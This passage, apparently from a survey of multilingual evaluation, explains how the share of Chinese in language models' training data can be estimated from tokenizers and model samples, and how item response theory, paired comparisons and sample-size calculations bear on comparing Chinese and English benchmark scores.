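*Data Mixture Inference* shows how to turn such a list into an estimate of language shares. The researchers take sample text in every language that may be in the mixture and apply the merges to it one at a time. Before each merge, they count how often every pair occurs in each language. The pair that the tokenizer merged next, *m*, must have been at least as frequent in the whole mixture as any other pair *p*. With two languages, this gives

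share₁ × count₁(*m*) + share₂ × count₂(*m*) ≥ share₁ × count₁(*p*) + share₂ × count₂(*p*)

for every *p*. The counts are known and the shares are not.

A toy mixture of English and Chinese shows how these inequalities narrow down the answer. The most common Chinese character is 的, which takes up three bytes, and a tokenizer that works on bytes has to join two of them first. The counts here are invented and refer to a million bytes of text:

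| Pair | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| *h* + *e* | 24,000 | 0 |
| *i* + *n* | 20,000 | 0 |
| first two bytes of 的 | 0 | 16,000 |
| *o* + *r* | 10,000 | 0 |

If the tokenizer merged the pairs in the order of the table, that order puts bounds on *c*, the Chinese share of its training text. The second merge, *i* + *n*, must have been at least as frequent as the third, the bytes of 的, so 20,000 × (1 − *c*) ≥ 16,000 × *c*, and *c* is at most 55.6 percent. The bytes of 的 must have been at least as frequent as *o* + *r*, so 16,000 × *c* ≥ 10,000 × (1 − *c*), and *c* is at least 38.5 percent.

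Four merges leave a wide range of possible Chinese shares, but a real list has many thousands of merges. If the bytes of 的 were merged much later, just after an English pair with a count of 2,000 and just before one with a count of 1,900, the Chinese share would have to be between 10.6 and 11.1 percent.

The inequalities contradict each other slightly because the researchers' sample text differs from the text the developer used. The researchers therefore allow each inequality to fail by some amount and search for the shares that make the total failure as small as possible. This is a linear program, a standard optimization problem in which the unknowns are only multiplied by known numbers and added. Solving it with the first 30,000 merges of a commercial tokenizer can take up to a day.

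### How accurate the tokenizer estimates are

The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures, 100 for each setting. For mixtures of ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points, compared with 12 points for random guessing. The results were just as good with 112 languages. The percentage-point figures are converted from the average squared errors, which the researchers report on a logarithmic scale.

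These tests overstated the method's accuracy because the sample text came from the same web collection as the tokenizers' training text. With samples from Wikipedia instead, the typical error rose to about 1.7 points. This is a hard test, but a developer's real data will also differ from public samples in unknown ways. An error of this size would hide a Chinese share of 1 percent.

Errors are likely to be larger for Chinese than for European languages. Some tokenizers, including those of the early Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, start from whole characters instead of bytes, and for these the typical error was about 0.9 points even with matching text. The researchers suggest that in a language with many characters, each pair is rarer and comes later in the list, so the early merges underrepresent the language. In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*,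 Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried the method on an equal mixture of English, French, Chinese and Japanese. It erred in this direction, overestimating the first two languages and underestimating the others. Their own method, which estimates a token's frequency from its position in the vocabulary, reduced the average relative error from 9.1 to about 3 percent. They could not test it on Qwen or DeepSeek, whose training text is not public.

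*Data Mixture Inference* estimates that 39.0 percent of the tokenizer training text for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was in languages other than English, compared with 3.2 percent for GPT-3.5. French had the largest non-English share at 2.9 percent, followed by Russian and Spanish at 2.8 percent each, while Chinese had only 0.8 percent. Even if the true Chinese share were twice the estimate, it would still be a small part of the mixture.

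The tokens suggest that much of this Chinese was of poor quality. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had experts label the tokens of three or more Chinese characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Of roughly 1,660 such tokens, 773 were spam, mostly from gambling and pornography. According to the same paper, DeepSeek-V3 has about 10,000 such tokens and Qwen2.5 about 4,800, and at most 1 percent of them are spam.

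### Borrowed tokenizers

These estimates describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on mostly English text, for example, but used an extended version of GPT-4o's tokenizer. From the tokenizer alone, a researcher would estimate that 39 percent of the training text was in languages other than English, which may well be right for the tokenizer but badly wrong for gpt-oss.

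Developers often reuse another model's tokenizer. Meta built the Llama 3 tokenizer by copying the 100,000 merges of GPT-3.5 and adding 27,744 of its own, so most of the tokenizer's merges reflect OpenAI's choice of text. Even a developer who makes a new tokenizer may train it on different text from the model. *Data Mixture Inference* estimates that books made up 23 percent of the text for the first Llama tokenizer, while Meta reported 4.5 percent for the model. The same tokenizer showed no trace of Chinese, yet Llama 2 learned some Chinese with it.

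### Text sampled from the model

If 3 percent of a base model's training documents were in Chinese, about 3 percent of the documents it writes without a prompt should be in Chinese too. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, used this idea to estimate the language shares in several models' training data. They gave each model only the start-of-text marker and let it write 1,000 tokens, sampling each token with the probability the model assigned to it. They generated 100,000 texts per model this way and identified the language of each with fastText. For comparison, they also identified the languages of 100,000 Common Crawl documents.

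| Estimated share of texts, percent | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.7 | 16.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4 | 22.8 |

These are some of the few public estimates of how much Chinese recent models learned from. Qwen 2.5 would have trained on about 2.9 trillion Chinese tokens, or 16.2 percent of its 18 trillion. Llama 3.1, which Meta did not tune for Chinese, would have trained on about 400 billion, or 2.6 percent of the roughly 15 trillion tokens that the paper's figures imply. That is some 150 times as much Chinese as in Llama 2. The estimate for Llama 3.1 also agrees with the little that Meta has disclosed, since the samples were 7.7 percent non-English and Meta put the multilingual part of the mixture at 8 percent.

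To check the method, Takase and Honda compared their estimates for Llama 2 with Meta's published table. Kendall's rank correlation, another measure of how well two rankings agree, was 0.77 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 13-billion-parameter one. A value of 0.80 means that about nine out of ten pairs of languages were in the same order in both rankings. For OLMo and the Japanese model LLM-jp, whose training text is public, the values ranged from 0.61 to 0.71.

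This support is weaker than it may seem, because a rank correlation does not show whether the estimated shares are the right size. It would be the same if the method doubled the share of every language except English. The paper's table of shares repeats Meta's own figures for Llama 2, so it does not show how close the estimate for Chinese came to the true 0.13 percent. At that share, 100,000 samples would include only about 130 Chinese texts, and a language identifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would wrongly label about 100 others as Chinese.

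Luo and colleagues tested how accurately the shares of different kinds of text in training data can be estimated. They sampled text from models with published training recipes and measured the overlap between the estimated and true mixtures, where 100 percent is a perfect match. With six broad categories, the overlap was about 95 percent for two Llama models and OLMo, but 79 percent for another open model, Amber. With 87 programming languages, it was only 30 percent. Even a high overlap doesn't guarantee accurate estimates for rare categories, since leaving Chinese out of an estimate for Llama 2 would lower the overlap by only about 0.1 percentage points.

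The samples can also differ from the training mixture for reasons unrelated to the identifier. A model, especially a small one, may not reproduce the proportions of its training text exactly, and the samples for Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 came from versions with only three or four billion parameters. Each sample starts at the beginning of a document, so the method probably measures something closer to the share of documents than the share of tokens. If Chinese documents are shorter than English ones, the estimated number of Chinese tokens will be too high.

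Post-training makes the results even less reliable. For versions of Llama 2 with additional tuning, the correlation with Meta's table fell to about 0.6, so Takase and Honda used only base models. This excludes gpt-oss from the method, because OpenAI released it only in post-trained form.

Training on other models' output causes a similar problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned from answers written by a DeepSeek model, so its samples would probably reflect both Meta's data and DeepSeek's in unknown proportions. When such output is part of pretraining, the samples may give the right share of Chinese, but a reader cannot tell from them how much of it people wrote. This matters because machine-written Chinese may teach a model less about China than the same amount of text from Chinese books and websites.

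### Behavior on Chinese text

How well a model handles Chinese is the weakest evidence that it was trained on Mandarin. As the case of gpt-oss shows, good answers in Chinese suggest that the training data included some Chinese text, but not how much. Tests of how well a model predicts Chinese sentences or recognizes correct grammar depend less on knowledge learned in English, but their results also depend on the model's size, its tokenizer and the quality of the training text.

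The language in which a model reasons best might be another clue. Takase and Honda gave models school mathematics problems in Chinese and had them reason in either Chinese or English. Qwen2.5 solved 80.8 percent when it reasoned in Chinese and 76.8 percent in English, while Llama 3.1 solved 60.0 percent in Chinese and 66.4 percent in English. This matches the estimated shares of Chinese in their training data, but Qwen2.5's gap is only about ten problems.

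Failures are even harder to interpret. Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked models to explain or repeat the long Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary. GPT-4o explained 88.0 percent of the ordinary tokens and repeated 96.0 percent, but it explained only 43.7 percent of the spam tokens and repeated only 54.2 percent. GPT-4 Turbo, whose vocabulary splits these phrases into smaller pieces, repeated all of them.

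The researchers think that the Chinese spam was common in GPT-4o's pretraining text but missing from later training, since the model often answered one spam phrase with another. But OpenAI may instead have removed most of the spam pages after building the tokenizer, so that the spam tokens rarely appeared in pretraining. The test scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

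## What makes a Chinese test and an English test comparable

A model may score lower in Chinese than in English because it knows less Chinese or because the Chinese test is harder. To tell which, we need to know whether the two tests contain the same items, measure the same ability, and report it on the same scale. Tests with the same items may not measure the same ability, and tests that measure the same ability may not report it on the same scale.

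### Same items, same ability, same scale

Two tests have the same items if every question in one is a translation of a question in the other. They measure the same ability if success on both depends on the same knowledge and skill. They share a scale if a given score represents the same level of that ability on both.

The same questions can measure different abilities in different languages. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected examination questions in 91 languages, including 12,425 in Chinese, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to translate them into English. On questions that need no local knowledge, such as those on pure mathematics, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged 53.8 percent in English and 37.5 percent in the original languages. The mathematics was the same in both versions, so most of the drop must come from the language or from answers in the wrong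 form. For this model, the original questions largely tested reading. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 76.0 percent in English and 77.0 percent in the original languages, so both versions plausibly measured the same abilities for that model.

Two tests can also measure the same ability on different scales. Belebele tests reading comprehension in every language, but the scores depend on who translated the questions. According to *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), models scored 98.8 percent in English, 94.1 percent on human translations of the same questions, and 97.7 percent on machine translations. The gap with English was therefore 4.7 percentage points on the human translations and 1.1 on the machine translations.

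Two tests can be on the same scale even if they share only some of their items. For example, an examination board can repeat a few of last year's questions in this year's paper and use the results on them to adjust for the new questions being harder or easier.

### Why equal accuracy does not mean equal ability

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of one model that scores 50 percent on this year's exam and another that scores 60 percent on last year's. The second model may be better, or last year's questions may have been easier. The same uncertainty arises when comparing scores on a Chinese exam and an English one.

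Differences between real examinations can have a large effect on scores. *INCLUDE* (2024), the predecessor of INCLUDE-2.0, gathered local examinations in 44 languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 89.5 percent on the Albanian questions and 66.1 percent on the Chinese ones, but it is unlikely to know Albanian better than Chinese. The Chinese questions include professional examinations, on which it scored 52.1 percent, while the Albanian questions do not. *INCLUDE* warns that difficulty may vary between languages, and within one language if the examinations come from different sources.

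The number of options per question matters too. Suppose a model scores 70 percent on both a Chinese test with four options and an English test with two. If it guesses at random whenever it does not know the answer, it knows 60 percent of the Chinese answers but only 40 percent of the English ones.

### Measurement invariance

Testing agencies met this problem when they began to translate examinations for people. The international PISA study, for example, gives 15-year-olds in many countries the same questions in their own languages. Its comparisons depend on measurement invariance, which means that students of the same ability have the same chance of answering an item correctly, whichever language they read it in. In symbols,

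P(correct | ability, language) = P(correct | ability).

Testing researchers distinguish several degrees of invariance between two versions of a test. In the weakest, both versions measure the same ability. Under metric invariance, each item also separates strong from weak test-takers equally sharply in both versions, so a gap between two test-takers means the same in either language. The claim that Qwen leads Llama by more in Chinese than in English needs metric invariance. Under scalar invariance, the items are also equally difficult. A score in one language can be compared directly with a score in the other only under this condition, so the claim that Qwen is as good in Chinese as in English needs it.

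Invariance can fail for individual items. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder or easier in one language even after accounting for the overall difference between the languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) cites earlier research that traced DIF in translated aptitude tests to changes in linguistic difficulty, item format and cultural familiarity. The literature on international school assessments describes procedures for finding and removing such items.

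### Item response theory

A test-taker's accuracy depends on both its ability and the difficulty of the items. Item response theory (IRT) estimates the two separately by fitting one of three common versions of a formula to a table of which test-takers answered which items correctly.

The one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability *θ* and each item a difficulty *b* on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is

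P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*))).

Ability and difficulty are measured in units called logits. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73 percent if ability is one logit higher and 88 percent if it is two logits higher.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a* for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Discrimination (*a*) is how sharply an item separates strong from weak test-takers. If one test-taker is a logit above the item's difficulty and another is a logit below, their chances of answering correctly are 88 and 12 percent when *a* = 2, but 62 and 38 percent when *a* = 0.5. A right answer on the second item therefore gives much less information about who is stronger.

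The three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter *c*, the chance that even a very weak test-taker answers correctly:

P = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

On a question with four options, *c* might be about 0.25. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty then has a 62.5 percent chance of answering correctly, instead of 50 percent.

A small gap between two scores near the top of a test can reflect a large difference in difficulty, which is easier to see in logits. If all Belebele items were equally difficult, the rise from 94.1 to 97.7 percent between human and machine translations would be a shift of about 1 logit, enough to lift a score of 50 percent to 73.

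The zero point of an IRT scale is arbitrary, since adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities. Fitting the English and Chinese answers separately therefore produces two scales with unrelated zero points. Aligning them requires anchor items, which the researcher assumes are equally difficult in both languages. IRT can find items that depart from the rest, but if every Chinese translation were harder by the same amount, anchors included, the results would look exactly as if every model were less able in Chinese.

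### An item that is harder in Chinese

Suppose that Chinese items are 0.5 logits harder than English ones overall, and that one particular item has a difficulty of 0 in English and 1.3 in Chinese. Subtracting the language-wide gap of 0.5 leaves a Chinese difficulty of 0.8. A model of ability 1 has these chances of answering correctly:

- in English, 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − 0))) = 73 percent
- in Chinese, 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − 0.8))) = 55 percent

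Something about this item makes it harder in Chinese, perhaps an awkward translation or an unfamiliar unit of measurement. The model's general weakness in Chinese can't explain the 18-point drop, because the calculation has already removed that effect.

Such shifts can cancel out in the total. Suppose a second item also has a difficulty of 0 in English but −0.8 in Chinese, after the same correction. The model has an 86 percent chance of answering it correctly in Chinese. Its average over the two items is 73 percent in English and 70 percent in Chinese, although its chance is 18 points lower in Chinese on the first item and 13 points higher on the second. Nearly equal totals are therefore weak evidence that the items work the same way in both languages.

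### Do items keep their difficulty across languages?

Dhar and colleagues ran the most direct test of these ideas on language models. They used MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 400 questions in seven languages from Global MMLU, a translated version of the MMLU knowledge test. Both sets include Chinese. They collected 568,900 answers by running 102 models on MGSM and 103 on Global MMLU, all instruction-tuned and with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They fitted all three IRT models separately to each language version, and for Global MMLU also to each of six subject areas.

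If the items work the same way in every language, their order from easiest to hardest should be similar across languages. The researchers measured this with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. On MGSM, W was 0.544 for difficulty in the one-parameter model, but only 0.185 for discrimination in the two-parameter model. W would average about 0.09 for 11 unrelated rankings, so the agreement on discrimination was not far above chance. W for guessing was 0.408. On Global MMLU, W for difficulty ranged from 0.514 to 0.659 across subject areas.

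Low agreement could mean that 102 models are too few to estimate discrimination. To check, the researchers split the models into two halves and fitted each half separately. The two sets of discrimination estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.61 within a language, compared with 0.10 between languages, so most of the disagreement between languages is real. An item that separates good models from poor ones in English may fail to do so in Chinese, which undermines metric invariance as well as scalar invariance.

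The agreement on difficulty is partly due to the similarity of European languages. When Dhar and colleagues removed all the Indo-European languages, W for difficulty rose slightly on MGSM, to 0.560, and they concluded that these languages had not inflated it. But W tends to be higher when fewer rankings are compared. The average rank correlation between pairs of languages, which can be calculated from W, fell from 0.50 to 0.45 on MGSM and from 0.52 to 0.41 on Global MMLU. The Global MMLU result is rough because only Chinese, Japanese and Swahili remained in that comparison.

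#### DIF in Chinese

The researchers looked for DIF by comparing each language with English. They chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages (63 of the 250 on MGSM). They used these anchors to align the two difficulty scales, then tested whether the difficulty of each remaining item had shifted, correcting for multiple tests.

| Global MMLU, compared with English | Items with significant DIF | Average shift in logits |
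|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% | 1.051 |
| French | 22.4% | 1.124 |
| German | 25.3% | 1.326 |
| Chinese | 26.1% | 1.417 |
| Japanese | 26.6% | 1.412 |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 2.668 |

About a quarter of the Chinese items were harder or easier than the general gap explains, a share close to German's and far from Swahili's. A shift of 1.417 logits would turn a 50 percent chance of a correct answer in English into about 20 or 80 percent in Chinese. The true average shift is probably smaller, because this figure ignores the direction of each shift, so random estimation errors add to it. Plain arithmetic problems can also change difficulty in translation. On MGSM, an average of 48.3 percent of items showed DIF across the ten languages other than English, with a range of 34 to 63 percent.

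In the one-parameter model, W for difficulty was higher for the science and medical questions in Global MMLU (0.647) than for the rest (0.564). Dhar and colleagues suggest that well-defined facts and reasoning steps keep more of their difficulty in translation than culturally situated knowledge does. But science, technology, engineering and mathematics questions also had the highest share of items with DIF, 45.1 percent, against 23.5 percent in the humanities. Perhaps these questions differ so much in difficulty that their order stays similar even when the difficulty of individual questions shifts a lot. Restricting a comparison to science questions therefore does not guarantee a common scale.

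Rankings of models are more consistent across languages than the items are. The researchers used the one-parameter model to choose the most informative half of the items in one language. They then ranked models not used in that selection by their scores on the same items in another language. The median correlation between this ranking and the ranking on the full test in that language was 0.949 on MGSM and 0.877 on Global MMLU. On MGSM, a random half of the items would do about as well. With the two-parameter model, the median correlation on Global MMLU fell to 0.777. Claims that one model beats another in Chinese are therefore safer than claims about how far a model's Chinese falls short of its English. The study included no larger models, which may behave differently.

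### Comparing answers item by item

Parallel tests make it possible to compare a model's two answers to the same question, which shows more than the two accuracies do. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *P-MMEVAL*, built a set of eight parallel tests in ten languages and defined a cross-lingual accuracy consistency ratio. From English to Chinese, it is

ratio = (items correct in both English and Chinese) / (items correct in English).

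Two invented models with the same accuracies on 100 items show what the ratio adds:

| Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in both languages | 60 | 50 |
| Correct in English only | 20 | 30 |
| Correct in Chinese only | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong in both languages | 15 | 5 |
| Accuracy in English / Chinese | 80% / 65% | 80% / 65% |
| Ratio, English to Chinese | 75% | 62.5% |

Model A keeps a larger share of its English ability in Chinese. Model B's ratio is lower, but it also answers 15 questions correctly only in Chinese, which the ratio doesn't count. A lucky guess in Chinese raises the ratio, and a model that answers the same question inconsistently would score below 100 percent even between two runs in English. Ideally, a tester would therefore also report that English-to-English ratio as a ceiling.

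The English-to-Chinese ratio depends heavily on where the test comes from. Zhang and colleagues compared five tests that originated in English with one logical reasoning test that originated in Chinese. The ratio was exceptionally high on the Chinese-origin test, often higher than for any other language, but only respectable on the English-origin tests. Similarly, Qwen models did worse in Chinese than in Spanish and Portuguese across most of the P-MMEval tasks, although Chinese was their second-largest training language. Origin may not be the only cause, because Zhang and colleagues used a single Chinese-origin test, which had only 80 questions per language and tested a different skill from the others.

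Another paired measure counts identical answers, including wrong ones. In *MuBench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translated English benchmarks into 60 other languages and measured multilingual consistency, the share of questions on which a model chooses the same option in two languages. If model A chose the same wrong option in English and Chinese on 9 of the 15 questions it got wrong in both, its consistency would be 69 percent. Repeating a mistake in both languages suggests that the model draws on the same knowledge in each, although a faulty question could also cause this. Because consistency tends to rise with accuracy, the researchers also divide it by the model's average accuracy in the two languages. For model A, this gives 0.69 / 0.725, or 0.95.

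Romanou and colleagues compare a model's answers to the same questions in English and the original language to separate language ability from knowledge. They take the share of questions about a particular region that a model gets right only in English, then subtract the same share for questions that need no regional knowledge. The remainder should be regional knowledge that the model can use in English but not in the original language. Across 24 models, the share ranged from 9.3 to 57.5 percent before the subtraction and was at most 5.8 percentage points after it, so most of these failures seem to come from general difficulty with the language. The subtraction assumes that both kinds of question are equally hard to read, which may not be true of a question full of local terms.

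On the questions about a region, however, all four frontier models were 4.3 to 9.7 points more accurate in the original language than in English. They may recall local facts more easily in the language they learned them in. GPT-5.5's translations, which people did not fully check, may also have lost some of the meaning.

### Sampling error and test size

Even a perfectly comparable pair of tests contains a limited number of questions, and another set of equally good questions would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test as a random sample from a very large pool of possible questions. For a test of *n* independent questions and a share *p* of correct answers, the standard error is

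√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

and the 95 percent confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

When two scores come from different sets of questions, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If the questions are the same, the tester can instead analyze the difference on each question, which is more precise because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Wang measured this for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score.

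The table applies these formulas to tests of 228 and 545 questions, with scores around 70 percent. All figures are percentage points.

| | 228 questions | 545 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one score | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | ±5.9 | ±3.8 |
| Smallest significant difference, different questions | 8.4 | 5.4 |
| Smallest significant difference, same questions | 5.9 | 3.8 |
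| Difference detected 80 percent of the time, different questions | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| Difference detected 80 percent of the time, same questions | 8.5 | 5.5 |

The last two rows matter when choosing a test. A real difference of exactly the smallest significant size would reach significance only about half the time, because chance makes the observed difference smaller as often as larger. On a 228-question test, the real difference between two models must be at least 8.5 points for a tester to be fairly sure of detecting it, even if both models answer the same questions. A 3-point lead on such a test is too small to show that one model is better at Chinese.

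The approach behind the rule of thumb for two models on one test also works for one model in two languages. The variance of the paired difference is the share of questions answered correctly in exactly one language, minus the square of the difference in scores. For model A above, this is 0.25 − 0.15², or 0.2275. On a test of 228 questions, the 15-point gap between its English and Chinese scores would have a margin of about 6 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. A Chinese test and an English test written separately have no matching questions, so the larger figures for different questions apply. Those figures account only for chance in which questions were drawn, not for any difference in difficulty between the tests.

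Scores by subject are even less certain. The Chinese part of INCLUDE's smaller release has more than 500 questions, but only 71 are on business and commerce. GPT-4o scored 53.5 percent on these, with a margin of error of almost 12 points either way.

Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80 percent of the time takes about 970 questions, and advises makers of new tests to include at least 1,000. His example assumes the tester scores each answer by the model's probability for the right option. If each answer counts as right or wrong, Wang's rule of thumb implies about 1,800 questions at a score of 70 percent.

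Asking each question several times and averaging the results can partly make up for a shortage of questions, because it reduces the randomness in a model's answers. For a programming test of 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models scoring about 50 percent must differ by 11 points for the test to tell them apart if the tester ignores the pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and combining it with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

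Adding languages does not help in the same way. A ten-language version of MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are the same 250 problems in each language. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error of the overall score rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. An average over many languages is therefore less precise than an average over the same number of unrelated questions, and the Chinese score still comes from only 250 questions.

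## Tests translated from English into Chinese

A translated test is meant to contain the same questions in English and Chinese, but a translator can make a question easier or harder, or turn it into a different question. Most multilingual testing runs this risk. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 56 percent of the language versions in 242 datasets were translated from English.

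### The main parallel tests

| Test | Chinese version | Translation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU | 14,042 questions, four options | professional translators | knowledge in 57 school and university subjects |
| Global MMLU | about 14,000 questions, four options | text taken from MMMLU | the same, with labels for culture-bound questions |
| MMLU-ProX | 11,829 questions, ten options | a language model, with expert checks on a sample | harder knowledge and reasoning |
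| Belebele | 900 questions, four options | people, with no machine translation | reading comprehension |
| MGSM | 250 problems | translated from GSM8K, an English set | school mathematics |
| XNLI | pairs of sentences | professional translators | whether one sentence follows from another |
| BenchMAX | ten tasks | machine translation, then correction by three native speakers | reasoning, following instructions, writing code, long texts and more |

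Global MMLU and MMMLU are the same test in Chinese. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) covers 42 languages and, for ten of them, including Chinese, uses the professional translations from OpenAI's MMMLU. A good Chinese score on one therefore does not independently confirm a good score on the other. The shifts in difficulty that Dhar and colleagues found in a quarter of the Chinese questions also arose in these professional translations.

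MMLU-ProX (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is translated from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU whose ten answer options lower the chance score to 10 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated each question, then reviewed and revised its own translation. GPT-4.1 then checked for serious discrepancies with the English. Two professional translators rated a sample of the Chinese questions for accuracy, giving an average of 4.70 out of 5, but a few questions could still be unusable because of translation errors.

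The gap between English and Chinese on this test varies by model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.5 percent in English and 78.0 in Chinese, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 65.7 in English and 58.4 in Chinese. GPT-4o did worse in English (59.9) than in Chinese (64.6), French or Spanish. Its low English score more likely reflects how the testers ran the model or read its answers than weak English.

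Belebele's translators could see the Chinese passage while translating its questions, and a second person proofread their work. Bandarkar and colleagues told the translators to stay close to the original where a translation might be ambiguous. They accepted the risk of "translationese", the unnatural wording typical of translations, to keep the questions equally difficult in every language. In *BenchMAX*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead had three native speakers edit each machine-translated item.

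### Errors that change the question

Dropping a few words in translation can change the right answer. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) found examples in mGSM-Symbolic, a machine-translated relative of MGSM. In one problem, five apartment complexes have eight vacant apartments each, so the answer is 40. The Chinese version says that every apartment is vacant, which makes the answer 500, so a model that understands the Chinese is marked wrong.

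In another problem, the task is to find what percentage of 900 puppies have spots. In the English version, 702 of them belong to Ibrahim, whose dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", and the expected answer is 801 out of 900, or 89 percent. The Chinese version has only "13 puppies", so by its wording 99 of the 900 have spots, or 11 percent. None of twelve models got a point in Chinese for this problem or for a version of it with different numbers, although they averaged 30.6 percent on the other Chinese problems.

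Beesetty had used a program to compare the numbers in all the language versions. It caught the apartment error but missed the puppy error, because that translation had kept every number. The puppy error was found only after native speakers and an automatic judge disagreed about why the models had failed.

Professionally translated tests can still contain mismatched questions. In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) checked 228 questions from the Chinese MMMLU, four per subject, and found two whose English counterparts were entirely different questions. Both were among the four world history questions, so the fault may be concentrated in that subject. The check compared the letters of the correct answers, so it would miss mismatched pairs that share a letter. A mismatch does not necessarily distort the Chinese score, but it invalidates any comparison of a model's answers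 to that question in the two languages.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated how much translation errors lower test scores on average. They used English tests translated into European languages by the translation service DeepL, and had several language models mark the translation errors. A model was about 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer a question correctly if the translation contained an error, even after the researchers accounted for whether it could answer the English original. GPT-5.2 marked errors in 63 percent of the cases, which implies that errors lowered scores by about 4 points overall.

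The ranking of the eight models barely changed when the researchers predicted how they would score without the translation errors. Translation errors may therefore distort a comparison of one model's English and Chinese scores more than a comparison of two models' Chinese scores. But the study did not include Chinese, and questions that are hard to translate may also be hard to answer for other reasons.

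### Wording that gives the answer away

Translation can also make a question easier. *Recovered in Translation (2026)* shows that translating a question separately from its answer options can reveal the right answer through grammatical gender. Chinese has no grammatical gender, but its measure words, which go between a number and a noun and depend on the noun, can have the same effect. In an invented example, the reader must complete "Anna brought a ..." with "dictionary", "pen", "scarf" or "photograph". The English "a" fits all four. If the translator writes 安娜带来了一本, only the dictionary fits, because 本 is the measure word for books.

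That cue helps any model that knows Chinese grammar, but a cue left over from English helps some models more than others. Suppose an English passage says that two brothers buried the hatchet, and the translator writes 兄弟俩埋下了斧头, which means only that they buried an axe. The correct option is that they made peace. A model trained on a lot of English may recognize the English idiom, while a model trained mainly on Chinese is more likely to take the axe literally. The question then partly measures knowledge of English.

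Such cues might explain why models scored higher on machine translations of Belebele than on human ones (97.7 against 94.1 percent), if the machine translations followed the English more closely. Errors by the human translators would explain the difference equally well.

### American content

Even a perfect translation keeps the content of the original. The instructions in MMLU's Moral Scenarios section refer to moral standards in the United States, so a faithful Chinese version must too. Singh and colleagues had at least three people review each of 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from every subject, for whether the answer depended on knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English. It did for 28 percent of the questions overall, 68 percent of those in the humanities and about 3 percent of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Of the questions that required knowledge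 of Western culture, 73.9 percent were about the United States.

These translated questions test what a model knows about America and whether it can use that knowledge in Chinese. Much of that knowledge probably comes from English text. Models did better on these questions than on the others, probably because few were about science or medicine, which models found harder. Removing these questions therefore does not necessarily raise the scores.

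Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on the culture-bound questions and on the rest, and compared both rankings with the one for all 2,850 questions. Across languages, an average of 5.7 models changed rank on the culture-bound questions and 3.4 on the others. Chinese and Hindi were the most affected. Part of the difference comes from the sizes of the two groups. The other questions make up 72 percent of the full set, so a ranking based on them can hardly differ much from the overall one, and a ranking based on 792 culture-bound questions depends more on chance.

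### English originals in the training data

MMLU dates from 2020 and GSM8K from 2021, so their questions have had years to spread across the web and into training data. A model that has memorized an English question may recognize its Chinese translation. For example, if a model has memorized that a shop selling 37 lamps for 14 dollars each takes in 518 dollars, it can answer the Chinese version without calculating, because the numbers are the same. If a tester changes 37 to 38, the model has to calculate the new answer, 532.

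Uppadhyay and colleagues used two methods to look for such leaks in seven open models. The first compares a model's performance on each original item with its performance on nine paraphrases, since a clear advantage on the original suggests memorization. Models showed a significant advantage on the originals in 45.5 percent of model-language pairs for MGSM, compared with 2.0 percent for MMMLU and 1.7 percent for Global MMLU, both below the 5 percent expected by chance.

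The second method is a quiz in which the model must pick an item's exact wording from a set that includes reworded versions. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. For MGSM, models recognized 44.0 percent of the English items and an average of 29.6 percent in other languages. If the English scores are more inflated than the Chinese ones, the gap will look larger than it is. For MMMLU, the average was 19.6 percent, no better than guessing.

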